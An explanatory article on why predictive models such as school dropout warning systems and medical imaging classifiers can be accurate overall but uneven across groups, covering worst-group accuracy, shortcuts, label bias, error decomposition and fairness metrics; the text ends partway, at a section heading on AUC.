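# Keeping a model's predictive accuracy even across groups when its training data are uneven

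## What does it mean for a model to be accurate overall but not for every group?

A predictive model uses known facts about a case to guess an unknown one. A school's model uses a pupil's absences, test scores and grade to estimate the probability that the pupil will leave before graduating. A hospital's model uses a scan to estimate the probability of a diagnosis. Such models are usually judged by their overall accuracy, the share of all cases they predict correctly. That share can be high even when a model predicts poorly for one gender, one school, one grade, or the pupils who filled in a survey on a particular day.

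Schools mostly use these models as early warning systems, which identify pupils at risk of dropping out so that staff can step in. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) cites a federal survey in which 52% of respondents had some version of such a system by the 2014–15 school year. Türkiye's education ministry has just started a simple one that tracks ninth-graders' absences in 75 schools, as Kalaycı (2026) reported in *MEB, Okul Terkini Önlemek İçin Erken Uyarı Sistemi Başlattı*.

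### Building and testing a model

Wisconsin ran its Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) from 2012 to 2023, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). Each year the state's education department trained a new model for each grade on the five most recent cohorts whose graduation outcomes it knew. For example, the training data for the 2020–21 eighth-grade model came from pupils who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. For each pupil, the department had more than 40 features (such as test scores, race, gender, family income and school size) and the graduation outcome.

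Training means adjusting the model until its average error over all those past pupils is as small as possible. This is called empirical risk minimisation, or ordinary training. The trained model then uses a current pupil's features to estimate the probability that the pupil will graduate on time. DEWS labelled a pupil "high risk" if that probability plus a margin of error was below 78.5%. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction gives the example of a high-risk pupil with low attendance, which the school can then try to improve.

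A model can fit its training data closely and still predict new cases badly, so developers hold back some cases for testing. In *Using Machine Learning to Identify the Most At-Risk Students in Physics Classes*, Yang, DeVore and colleagues (2020) split their students evenly between the training and test sets so that both would include a substantial number of students from underrepresented groups. If the test set has too few of these students, developers can't judge well how accurate the model is for them.

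### What counts as a group

A subgroup, or group, is any category that cases can be sorted into. The category can be demographic, such as gender, or organisational, such as school or grade. It can also be a circumstance of data collection, such as survey day, which is easy to forget because it describes how the data were collected rather than the pupil.

All three kinds can show up in school data. *Visuospatial, oculomotor, and executive reading skills evolve in elementary school*, a study of reading-related skills, checked whether an algorithm could work out a child's background from test performance alone. It could recover the survey period from every subtest, the school from one of them, and the child's sex clearly from one. When and where a child was tested can therefore matter, though this is not yet evidence that a model would predict worse for some of these children. In medicine, the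 angle of an X-ray can matter too. Among the circumstances of collection in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), images taken from back to front stood out because the share of diseased cases that the model caught was 12 percentage points higher for them.

Every pupil belongs to many groups, and a model's accuracy can differ between groups however pupils are sorted, including by characteristics that nobody has recorded. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) used algorithms to sort chest X-rays into clusters and found some with accuracy below 60%, while most were around 90%. Sorting the same images by recorded patient data revealed no groups with accuracy that low.

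### Overall accuracy is a weighted average

Suppose a model makes predictions for several groups. The correct predictions in each group add up to all the correct predictions, and dividing by the total number of cases gives:

overall accuracy = sum over groups of (group share × group accuracy)

A group's share is its size divided by the number of all cases. Take 1,000 pupils in four schools:

| School | Pupils | Share | Accuracy | Correct predictions |
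|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 0.70 | 92% | 644 |
| B | 200 | 0.20 | 86% | 172 |
| C | 80 | 0.08 | 75% | 60 |
| D | 20 | 0.02 | 60% | 12 |
| All | 1,000 | 1.00 | 88.8% | 888 |

Overall accuracy is 88.8%, which is close to school A's accuracy but far from school D's. The unweighted mean of the four schools' accuracies is 78.25%. The highest and lowest accuracies differ by 32 percentage points.

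Now suppose the developers find a way to raise school D from 60% to 90%. The model gets 18 of its 20 pupils right instead of 12, and overall accuracy rises by 0.6 points, to 89.4%. They could have had the same 0.6 points by lifting school A from 92% to just under 93%. If the model instead got every single pupil in school D wrong, overall accuracy would still be 87.6%. Anyone who chooses between models by overall accuracy will hardly notice school D. (Ordinary training has the same weighting built in, which is one of several reasons why gaps arise.)

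The machine-learning paper *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) therefore defines two measures besides average accuracy. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy in the group where it does worst, which is 60% in the example. Group-balanced accuracy is the unweighted mean of the group accuracies, 78.25%. This is also what overall accuracy would be if the four schools were equal in size and the model's accuracy in each stayed the same.

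### Two kinds of imbalance

If the training data have the same make-up as the four schools, they show group imbalance, which means that some groups supply many more training examples than others. This is separate from class imbalance, in which one outcome, such as graduating, is much more common than the other.

Class imbalance and group imbalance can each occur without the other. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared training methods on 12 data sets and recorded which imbalances each data set had. A set of hospital notes for predicting deaths had only class imbalance. One large collection of chest X-rays had only group imbalance, and another had both. The two often occur together in practice. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) examined four standard test sets for this kind of research and found a large class imbalance alongside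 a large group imbalance.

Class imbalance makes accuracy hard to interpret. A model that predicts no pupil will drop out is 90% accurate at a school where 10% drop out and 60% accurate at one where 40% do. It uses no information about any pupil and identifies no dropouts at either school. The 30-point gap in accuracy comes entirely from the base rate, the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome occurs. Wisconsin, where about 90% of pupils graduate on time, is close to the first case.

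Real models can come close to this empty rule. In *Evaluation of group fairness measures in student performance prediction problems*, Le Quy, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) trained several standard models to predict who would pass the bar exam, using data with about eight passes for every fail. One reached 89% accuracy. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy among those who passed and among those who failed, was 50%, the same as for a model that predicts everyone will pass.

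Milder cases are easier to overlook. *Predicting Long-Term Student Outcomes from Short-Term EdTech Log Data* (2024) used about two hours of records from educational software to predict which pupils were on track. The model classified 1,964 pupils correctly and 680 incorrectly, an accuracy of 74%, but it identified only 44% of the pupils who were not on track. In the physics classes that Yang, DeVore and colleagues studied, 10% to 20% of students got a D or an F or withdrew. A method from earlier work identified only 16% of these students, and tuning the model for the rare outcome raised that to 43%.

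Medical accuracy figures also need to be compared with each group's base rate. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across subgroups that an algorithm had picked out, but the base rate ranged from 8% to 61%. Calling every case healthy would be 92% accurate in the subgroup with the lowest base rate.

### Four measures beyond accuracy

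The remedy is to count the two kinds of error separately. Le Quy and colleagues illustrate this with an invented class of 100 students, 46 female and 54 male. They treat passing as the positive outcome. For a warning system it is more natural to call failing the positive outcome, since that is what the system should flag, and their counts then look like this:

| | Female | Male | All |
|---|---|---|---|
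| Failed, flagged (true positive) | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Failed, not flagged (false negative) | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Passed, flagged (false positive) | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Passed, not flagged (true negative) | 32 | 38 | 70 |

Accuracy is 81%, one point better than flagging nobody.

The **true positive rate**, called sensitivity in medicine and often recall in computer science, is the share of actual positives that the model flags. It flagged 11 of the 20 students who failed, or 55%. The rate was 60% for women (six of ten) and 50% for men (five of ten), a difference of one student, which is too small to read much into. The **false positive rate** is the share of actual negatives that the model wrongly flags, here 10 of 80, or 12.5%. It was 11% for women and 14% for men.

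Both rates depend on the cut-off, the risk score above which the model flags a student. A lower cut-off catches more of the students who will fail but also flags more of those who will pass. The **AUC** (area under the curve) doesn't require a cut-off. It is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. In the class of 100, there are 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs of one failing and one passing student, and the AUC is the share of those pairs in which the failing student has the higher risk score. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. DEWS had an AUC of 0.80.

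**Calibration** means that predicted risks match observed frequencies, so that about 30% of the cases given a 30% risk have the outcome. A model can rank cases well, as measured by AUC, and still be badly calibrated. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) evaluate ADNEX, which estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. On 894 new patients its AUC was 0.91, yet there were 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied. They note that dividing every probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but the new probabilities would count against major surgery even for women at extremely high risk.

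### When a warning system misses pupils in one group

DEWS scores consistently underestimated pupils' chances of graduating. Perdomo and colleagues call this benign for the state as a whole, since schools use the scores to decide whom to help first and the order was roughly right. It was less benign between groups, because the size of the error differed by race. Among pupils whose true graduation rate was 80%, White pupils scored around 0.35 and non-White pupils closer to 0.6. A school that started with the lowest scores would reach the White pupils first, though both groups were equally at risk.

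In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) built a research replica of the warning system at a public college in Ontario, using 168,550 student records. The replica had an AUC of 0.86, but among students who did not complete their programme, it missed 34% of those under 25 and 62% of those over 35. It also missed 32% of the men and 48% of the women. The records contain almost equal numbers of men and women, so a shortage of examples from women can hardly explain that gap.

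The rates that McConvey and colleagues publish imply that the model is roughly 84% accurate for students over 35 and 82% for those under 25, and roughly 84% for women and 82% for men. Older students and women complete their programmes more often, which raises the accuracy for their groups even though the model overlooks many of those who struggle. A college that compared only accuracy would conclude that the model served these students slightly better than the rest.

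Advisers have time for only some students. A student whom the system misses never appears on an adviser's list, and the places go to others, some of whom would have managed without help. Being flagged by mistake can also harm a student. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) reports that Wisconsin pupils called the high-risk label stigmatising and discouraging, and that DEWS was wrong nearly three quarters of the time when it predicted that a pupil would not graduate on time.

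How much an at-risk pupil loses when the model misses them depends on what the school does for the pupils who are flagged. Perdomo and colleagues compared Wisconsin pupils just above and below the high-risk cutoff and estimated that being labeled high-risk raised the chance of graduating on time by about 5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2 to 12, so the label may have had no effect.

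## Why does accuracy differ between groups?

Having too few examples of a group is only one reason for a gap, as the difference between men and women at the Ontario college showed. A model can also do worse for a group because it applies one rule that suits the majority, it relies on a shortcut, the group's data are less accurate, or the outcome is harder to predict in that group. A school that wants to narrow a gap needs to know which of these is causing it, since collecting more data helps with only some of them.

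### Too few examples

A model learns its rule from a sample. If the sample includes only 20 pupils from a school, two or three unusual ones can change the rule for that school, and a different 20 might have produced a different rule. With 2,000 pupils, the effects of unusual ones mostly cancel out. Flexible models, such as large neural networks, are especially prone to this problem because they can fit the quirks of individual cases.

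Developers can check for it by training the model repeatedly on different random samples and seeing how much its predictions for the group change. They can also add examples and see whether the group's error falls. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) found what looks like a clear case when they predicted book ratings from review text. The mean squared error was 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men. They estimated that more reviews from the less represented gender might eliminate the difference.

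Small groups don't always have higher error, though. Chen and colleagues also predicted deaths in intensive care from the notes on 25,879 patients. Error was lowest for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4% of the data, rather than for White patients, who made up 71%.

A group can even benefit when its share of the training data shrinks. Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, describe their earlier work on detecting Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where replacing some of the men in the training data with women slightly improved the results for both sexes. They suggest that this can happen when the same rule suits both groups but the data from one are less noisy, and therefore more informative. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) varied groups' shares of the training data from 0% to 100% and found that the usual explanations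 were unreliable, including the idea that under-represented groups gain most from a larger share.

### One rule fitted mainly to the majority

Suppose that every pupil in two schools has between 1 and 30 absences, and that each of these 30 numbers is equally common. In School A, which has 900 pupils, those with more than 10 absences are at risk. In School B, which has 100, only those with more than 20 are. A model that knows nothing but the number of absences has to use the same cut-off for everyone:

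| Rule | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag above 10 | 100% | 67% | 96.7% |
| Flag above 15 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Flag above 20 | 67% | 100% | 70% |
| Flag above 10 in A and above 20 in B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Ordinary training would set the cut-off at 10 absences, because each day above that adds 30 mistakes in School A and removes only about three in School B. The model therefore wrongly flags the third of School B's pupils who have 11 to 20 absences.

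More data of the same kind would not change this. With 90,000 pupils from A and 10,000 from B, the best single cut-off is still 10. Equal numbers from each school would not help either, because every cut-off from 10 to 20 would then give the same overall accuracy of 83.3%, and moving it would only change how the mistakes are split between the schools. A cut-off of 15 closes the gap, but with the original pupil numbers it makes 150 more mistakes in A and only about 17 fewer in B.

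Letting the rule depend on the school gives 100% accuracy in both schools, but it requires a record of each pupil's school and a model flexible enough to use it. Even a flexible model may not do as well as possible for each group. Petersen and colleagues discuss a study of chest X-rays in which the networks could probably have learned a separate rule for each sex, since a network can tell a patient's sex from the image. But when one sex was in the minority, they did worse for that sex than networks trained on it alone.

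Researchers can test for this cause by adding the group as a feature, training a more flexible model, or training a separate model for each group. If the minority's error falls and the majority's does not rise, the shared rule was at least part of the problem. A failed test is harder to interpret, because each separate model has fewer examples to learn from. Chen and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that separate models increased the error for every group.

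### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the outcome in most of the training data but not in every group. For example, a school might give a survey on Monday and hold a catch-up session on Friday for pupils who were away. Pupils who are often absent will be common on Friday, so a model could treat taking the survey on Friday as a sign of risk. It would then overestimate the risk for pupils who missed Monday because of a school trip.

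The standard test case is Waterbirds, a set of images made by Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They pasted birds cut from photographs onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land, so a model that uses only the background classifies 95% of these images correctly. The two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. The smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images.

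An ordinarily trained network reached an average accuracy of 97.3% on new images, but only 60.0% in its worst group. Sagawa and colleagues found the same pattern in two other data sets:

- **Hair colour in photographs of celebrities.** Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Average accuracy was 94.8% and worst-group accuracy 41.1%.
- **Whether one sentence contradicts another.** Contradictions in the training data often contain words like "never" or "nobody". Average accuracy was 82.5% and worst-group accuracy 65.7%.

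The Waterbirds network classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. It seems to have memorised these exceptions without learning to recognise other birds like them, so accuracy on the training data does not protect against shortcuts. When Sagawa and colleagues added a strong penalty that kept the network from fitting the training data perfectly, its average accuracy was still 95.7%, but its worst-group accuracy dropped to 21.3%.

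Developers can reveal a shortcut by testing the model on cases where the shortcut leads to the wrong answer, such as waterbirds on land or Friday pupils who are rarely absent. They have to suspect the feature first, and they need enough of these cases. A school can't create as many as it likes, the way Sagawa and colleagues could for their test set, which has each kind of bird on land and water equally often.

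Methods designed for this problem have since done much better on Waterbirds. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists several with worst-group accuracies of about 87% to 91%. But *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) found that the best method on Waterbirds was the second-worst on NICO++, another image dataset. So although Waterbirds illustrates well how a shortcut works, a method's results on it are a poor guide to how well the method will work on other data.

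### Worse-measured features or labels

Suppose that School B counts every late arrival as an absence. Twenty recorded absences in School B could then mean the same as ten in School A, and the difference between the two cut-offs would come from record-keeping. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) calls this feature bias and gives an example from criminal justice. If a Black defendant is likely to have more drug arrests than a White defendant who poses the same risk, a model that uses past arrests will rate him as the higher risk. If the outcomes are recorded accurately, a model that also uses group membership can correct for this by giving arrests a different weight for each group, but it can't recover information that nobody collected.

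Errors in the recorded outcome, or label bias, are harder to deal with. If School B records many dropouts as transfers, a model will learn that School B's pupils have a fairly low risk of dropping out. Letting the rule depend on the school would only help the model learn this mistake more precisely. The model would then appear accurate when tested on School B's own records, because they contain the same mistake.

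Medical records can have a similar flaw, because doctors can't record a disease they never test for. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) studies what happens when doctors test one group less often than another at the same risk. Undertesting alone does not create a gap in the model's performance if the groups are otherwise alike, but it can if they also differ in their risks and in how those risks relate to the features.

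A national child-welfare model in South America seems to have problems with both features and labels. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) reports that the model predicts which children will receive a particular administrative intervention, but caseworkers interpret the result as a child's risk of vulnerability. The model has an AUC of 0.94, yet it rated children with national citizenship as high risk 1.62 times as often as foreign children, even though migrant children are plausibly at greater risk. Many migrant children have no national identification number, so they are probably under-represented in the records.

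Label errors can also make a model's accuracy look more uneven than it is. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) simulated biased annotations for one group in a task where a model outlines regions of an image, and measured the overlap between the model's outlines and the annotated ones on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap between groups for a corrected model was 0.006 when measured against the accurate outlines and 0.120 against the biased ones. Random errors can have the same effect. Petersen and colleagues cite a finding that labels in standard chest X-ray collections are least reliable for the oldest patients, so a model may be more accurate for these patients than its test results indicate.

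Petersen and colleagues stress that no one can tell from the existing records alone whether the labels in them are biased. Someone has to obtain better labels for at least some of the cases. For instance, a school could phone the families of 50 pupils recorded as transfers and find out how many of them are enrolled anywhere.

### Outcomes that are harder to predict

In one school, most pupils who drop out might first attend less and less for months, while pupils in another might leave suddenly to take a job. Even the best possible model would be less accurate in the second school if its only inputs were attendance and grades.

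Petersen and colleagues give several medical examples. Ultrasound images of obese patients tend to be of lower quality. Older patients more often have several diseases at once, which can complicate prediction. In the chest X-ray study, networks trained only on women still did worse for women than for men on some diseases, including collapsed lungs. This may be because breast tissue hides part of the chest.

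However, *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) describes later experiments on two widely used chest X-ray collections, which suggest that the gaps in accuracy between men and women come from the collections and not from physiology. Label errors, differences in image quality and other differences between the patients could all be responsible. A group can seem harder to predict because its data were measured badly. The evidence that it really is harder to predict is stronger if its error stays high with more examples, more flexible models and checked labels, but falls when the model gets new information about each person.

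### Splitting the error into bias, variance and noise

Chen and colleagues offer a way to tell some of these causes apart. They imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a new random sample, and split a group's average error into three parts:

group error = noise + bias + variance

**Noise** is the error that even the best possible rule would make with the available features. **Bias** is the extra error that arises when the model's typical prediction across these samples differs from the best possible rule's prediction. **Variance** is the change in error that arises when individual training runs stray from the typical prediction. For yes-or-no predictions, straying reduces the error wherever the typical prediction is wrong, so variance counts as negative there. The gap in error between two groups is the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance.

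Having too few examples mainly increases variance, and using an overly simple rule for all groups increases bias. School B's 33% error is all bias if the model could have used each pupil's school as an input. If nobody recorded the school, no rule could do better overall, so it makes more sense to count those errors as noise. Chen and colleagues state that this scheme does not cover biased labels.

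Learning curves help to estimate how much of each group's error comes from variance and how much from noise or bias. Developers train the model on increasingly large random subsets of the data and plot each group's error on held-out cases. The error usually falls quickly and then levels off, roughly following a power law. The part that disappears with more data is mostly variance, and the floor that remains consists of noise and any lasting bias. If two groups' curves approach the same floor, more examples should close the gap. If the floors differ, a more flexible model is worth trying, and if that doesn't lower the worse group's floor, the next step is to look for new features.

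We can't separate bias from noise precisely, because nobody knows the best possible rule. Extrapolating an error floor from small samples is also uncertain. Comparing two models on the same group is easier, because the noise is the same for both, so any difference in error must come from bias or variance.

Chen and colleagues tried this on census data, predicting whether 32,561 people earned more than $50,000 a year. Their model missed 39% of the men and 45% of the women who earned that much. This gap shrank by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, and they estimated that it would settle at about 4 percentage points with unlimited data. The model also wrongly predicted a high income for 11% of the lower-earning men and 3% of the lower-earning women. They estimated that this gap would still be about 8 points with unlimited data, so more data would hardly narrow it.

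One method estimated the noise at 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women, so men's incomes seem harder to predict from these features. Different base rates probably contribute. Outside management, 26% of the men and 9% of the women had high incomes, so a guess of "low" is right more often for the women.

To find features that might be missing, Chen and colleagues looked for clusters of people with especially large gaps in error rates between groups. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of the high-earning women but only 16% of the high-earning men. In all other occupations, the figures were 54% and 46%. They suggest that finer categories of management jobs could help. In the intensive care data, error rates for cancer patients ranged from 12% to 30% between ethnic groups, so cancer patients are an obvious group to seek better information about.

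They also prove that if the noise differs between two groups, no model can have equal expected errors for both unless it uses new information or makes predictions that are worse than the best possible ones. Forcing equality in that situation closes the gap by making predictions worse for the better-served group, which is known as levelling down.

### Does a gap mean that the model is at fault?

Suppose that at two more schools, P and Q, 5% of pupils with few absences drop out, as do 50% of pupils with many. The best model predicts that pupils with few absences will stay, and is right for 95% of them. For pupils with many absences, either prediction is right half the time. If 90% of pupils at School P have few absences, but only 50% at School Q do, the model is 90.5% accurate at P and 72.5% accurate at Q, a gap of 18 points. No model could do better for any of these pupils without more information.

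*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument in general. It studies ideal models, which give everyone the true probability of the outcome given the features, and distinguishes four simple ways groups can differ. Two of these, covariate shift and outcome shift, apply when the features influence the outcome, and the other two, label shift and presentation shift, apply when the outcome produces the features, as a disease produces symptoms.

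| Shift | What differs | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | How common the features are | The risk for given features | Schools P and Q |
| Outcome | The risk for given features | How common the features are | Schools A and B |
| Label | The base rate | How people with the same outcome look | A reading disorder is more common in one school but causes the same mistakes in both |
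| Presentation | How people with the same outcome look | The base rate | The disorder is equally common but causes different mistakes in bilingual pupils |

Even an ideal model does not guarantee equal performance across groups in any of these cases, which is related to the conflict between calibration and equal error rates. In all of them except covariate shift, knowing the group generally improves the predictions, because the group provides information about the outcome that the features don't.

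Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend a weighted evaluation alongside the usual comparison of groups. Developers weight the people in the whole population so that their mix of features matches that of the group being studied. They then compare the model's performance on the weighted population with its performance in the group. In the example, they would weight the pupils of both schools so that half have few absences. The weighted accuracy is 72.5%, the same as in School Q, so the mix of absences explains School Q's result.

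Developers can also match the groups on the outcome or on the model's risk score. Matching on features fully explains the accuracy gap only under covariate shift. Matching on outcomes does so only under label shift, and only if the model doesn't use group membership. In other cases, matching on the risk score can explain the gap if the model is ideal for each group.

Even when an accuracy gap disappears after weighting, better training may have been able to narrow it. Suppose that a carelessly trained model makes avoidable mistakes about pupils with many absences in both schools. School Q has more of these pupils, so its accuracy is lower, and weighting still removes the gap. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't show whether a difference comes from a poor fit or would also appear with an ideal model.

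In a test on Californian census data, differences in features explained much of the variation between racial and ethnic groups in predicting income, but generally not in predicting who had public health insurance. For the insurance task, knowing a person's group improved predictions for nearly every group. A simpler check is to compare accuracy with base rates, which can rule out base rates as the reason for a gap. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* describes a cluster of chest X-rays in which few patients had the condition. That normally makes high accuracy easy, but accuracy was 10 points lower than for the other images.

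All of this assumes that the data represent the people on whom the school or hospital will use the model. Suppose instead that a survey reaches 80% of the pupils who will stay in school, but only 50% of the future dropouts in one school and 25% in another. (These are the rates in one of Pfohl and colleagues' simulations.) Two pupils, one from each school, who both have a true dropout risk of 50% will then appear to have risks of 38% and 24%. A model that fits the survey perfectly will reproduce these figures, and test data from the same survey won't reveal the error. If the chance of being in the data depends only on the features or the group, an ideal model that uses both still gives the right risks. But if it also depends on the outcome, as it does here, developers need outside knowledge of who is missing to correct the model.

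### Checking the explanations for three lung cancer models

Gaur, Vitale and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening*, investigated whether real gaps in accuracy between groups had medical explanations. They tested three models on 5,911 scans from a large American screening trial, 581 of them from people with lung cancer. Sybil analyses the whole scan, Venkadesh21 analyses small growths called nodules, and PanCan2b is a formula based on facts about the patient and the nodules.

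Whenever the researchers found a gap between two groups, they listed the ten risk factors whose frequency differed most between them. For each factor, they compared the groups again, once among people with the factor and once among people without it. If the gap persisted in either comparison, they concluded that the factor did not explain it.

Sybil had an AUC of 0.88 for women and 0.81 for men. Group size can't be the reason, since 58% of the scans came from men, and cancer was equally common in both sexes. Men had more often worked in hazardous jobs without a mask. Among people with that history, the AUC was 0.79 for both sexes, but among everyone else it was still 0.89 for women and 0.82 for men. Height was the only factor that made the difference statistically insignificant. Gaur and colleagues did not accept it as a medical explanation because height has no strong link to lung cancer.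 The height test was also weak, as only 6% of the women were in the taller group. Earlier studies of Sybil on other data found no such gap, so it may be specific to this sample.

Venkadesh21 caught 69% of the cancers in White participants and 39% in Black participants at a cut-off that wrongly flagged 10% of all the healthy scans. None of the risk factors explained the difference. Black participants contributed only 3% of the scans, so a shortage of examples is a plausible cause. But the test had only 28 scans of cancers in Black participants, and the 95% confidence interval for the 39% figure runs from 23% to 59%.

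Some other gaps did have medical explanations. Sybil did worse for people with a lower body mass index, which may be because more of them had emphysema, a lung disease that made Sybil's predictions less accurate. PanCan2b gave more false alarms to people who hadn't finished high school. This group was older and had larger nodules, and the difference was no longer substantial when Gaur and colleagues compared people of similar age or with nodules of similar size. The other two models also gave this group more false alarms, but neither age nor nodule size explained those differences.

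Gaur and colleagues call the unexplained gaps unfair, which is a stronger conclusion than their method supports, because they considered only factors the trial had recorded, and only one at a time. An unrecorded factor, or several factors together, could still explain a gap. The method could also make a gap seem explained when it isn't, because a real difference can easily lose statistical significance when a small group is split in two.

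### Why a gap can matter whatever its cause

A patient whose cancer a model misses because of emphysema is no better off than one whose cancer it misses for another reason. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) treats unequal performance as important because it leads to unequal outcomes. *One Size Fits None* (2025) argues that a system with substantial gaps in performance can be considered unfair.

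Petersen and colleagues develop this view furthest. They accept that some groups are harder to predict, but argue that this difficulty isn't fixed, because it depends on what doctors choose to measure. They cite a project on skin diseases that greatly reduced the differences in accuracy between skin colours by training models further on images with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy. They think nearly equal performance will often be possible without making predictions worse for anyone, although it may require new data or changes in clinical practice.

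This is compatible with most of what Pfohl and colleagues argue. A gap in accuracy doesn't prove that someone could have trained a better model on the same data, but someone also chose those data. The disagreement is about what to do when better data are expensive or unavailable, and whether the people who built the model have done anything wrong in that case.

In *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, the philosophers Lazar and Stone (2023) think that whether such a gap is unjust depends on whether it was avoidable. A model is unjust, even before anyone acts on its predictions, if its performance for a systematically disadvantaged group could improve without a disproportionate loss for advantaged groups. The injustice is less serious if the gap has an innocent statistical cause, and worse if the cause stems from past injustice. If School B served a disadvantaged neighbourhood, their principle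 would hardly require the cut-off of 15, which adds about nine mistakes in School A for every one it prevents in School B. It would require developers to let the rule depend on the school, since this adds no mistakes in School A. Under the same principle, Venkadesh21's lower sensitivity for Black participants could also be unjust, but Sybil's lower accuracy for men probably would not be, although Gaur and colleagues consider both unfair.

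## How is the gap between groups measured?

Developers usually measure the gap through disaggregated evaluation, which means computing one measure, such as accuracy, separately for each group in the test data. Pfohl and colleagues consider this critical, but they warn that equal results across groups are not reliable evidence of fairness. The size of the gap depends on which measure developers pick and how they reduce the groups' results to a single number, and either choice can make a large gap look small.

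### Reducing several results to one number

In the first example with four schools, the model was 92%, 86%, 75% and 60% accurate. There are at least five ways to summarise this:

| Summary | Value |
|---|---|
| Difference between best and worst | 32 points |
| Ratio of worst to best | 0.65 |
| Worst-group accuracy | 60% |
| Spread (standard deviation of the four results) | 12.2 points |
| Unweighted mean | 78.25% |

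The difference is the easiest to understand, but it would fall to zero if the model became 60% accurate everywhere. Worst-group accuracy would stay at 60%, so developers can't raise it by making predictions worse in the better-served schools. But it depends on a single group, which is often the smallest. School D has 20 pupils, and one more correct prediction there raises the figure by five points. The standard deviation uses all four results but doesn't show which school does badly. The unweighted mean stays the same if School B gains ten points and School D loses ten.

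Ratios have a different problem, which is that the result depends on whether developers compare a model's correct predictions or its mistakes. According to *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, popular fairness software such as Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360 reports ratios between groups, and some toolkits describe a model as fair only if these lie between 80% and 125%. The range comes from the law on disparate impact, which concerns practices that harm one group disproportionately. School C's accuracy is 82% of School A's, so the model would pass if developers compared accuracy. But it is wrong about 25% of the pupils in School C and 8% of those in School A, so mistakes are about three times as common in School C, which is well outside the range.

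### Accuracy, balanced accuracy and error rates

A gap in accuracy between groups depends on the groups' base rates as well as the model's skill. That is why the Ontario college's model looked slightly more accurate for students over 35, even though it missed 62% of those who didn't complete their programme.

Balanced accuracy, which gives actual positives and actual negatives equal weight, can be the same in two groups even when the model makes opposite kinds of error in them. If a model flags 90% of the future dropouts and 40% of the other pupils in one school, and 60% and 10% in another, its balanced accuracy is 75% in both. Yet it raises many false alarms in the first school and misses 40% of the future dropouts in the second.

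Comparing the true and false positive rates separately avoids this. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced the term **equalised odds** for the condition that both rates are the same in every group. It also defined a weaker condition, equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates when the positive outcome is the desirable one, such as repaying a loan. A common measure of how far a model is from equalised odds is the larger of the differences in the two rates between groups. In the invented class of 100 students, the true positive rates differed by 10 points and the false positive rates by about 2.5, so the equalised-odds gap is 10 points.

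A model that flags nobody satisfies equalised odds, just as a perfect model does, because its true positive and false positive rates are both zero in every group. The gap between groups is therefore uninformative unless developers also publish the rates.

A single cut-off can also affect two groups quite differently. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, tested models that predict how students will do on their next question or assignment. One data set came from Eedi, a platform with multiple-choice maths questions, and the other from the Open University, where they counted a score of 70 or more as correct. These are the results for one of their models, with a cut-off of 50%:

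| | Eedi: poorer pupils and others | Open University: women and men |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in AUC | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Equalised-odds gap | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| Share correct | 53% and 60% | 69% and 72% |

The difference in AUC is the same, but the equalised-odds gap is nine times as large on Eedi. The base rates probably explain most of this. Poorer pupils get fewer answers right, so the model gives their answers lower probabilities, and fewer reach 50%. That lowers both the true and the false positive rate for poorer pupils, even though the model ranks their answers almost as well as other pupils'.

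The best model can also depend on which of the two measures is used. Among the four models that Dang and colleagues tested on Eedi, the one with the largest difference in AUC (0.023) had the smallest equalised-odds gap (0.089), though only by a small margin.

The measured gap also depends on how the outcome is defined. When Dang and colleagues counted every Open University score of 40 (the official pass mark) or more as correct, the gap between men and women was larger than before and statistically significant for all four models. At 60 it wasn't significant for any of them, and at 70 it was significant again. They point out that an auditor using only one of these marks could have reached any of three conclusions from the same data.

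### AUC and curves that cross

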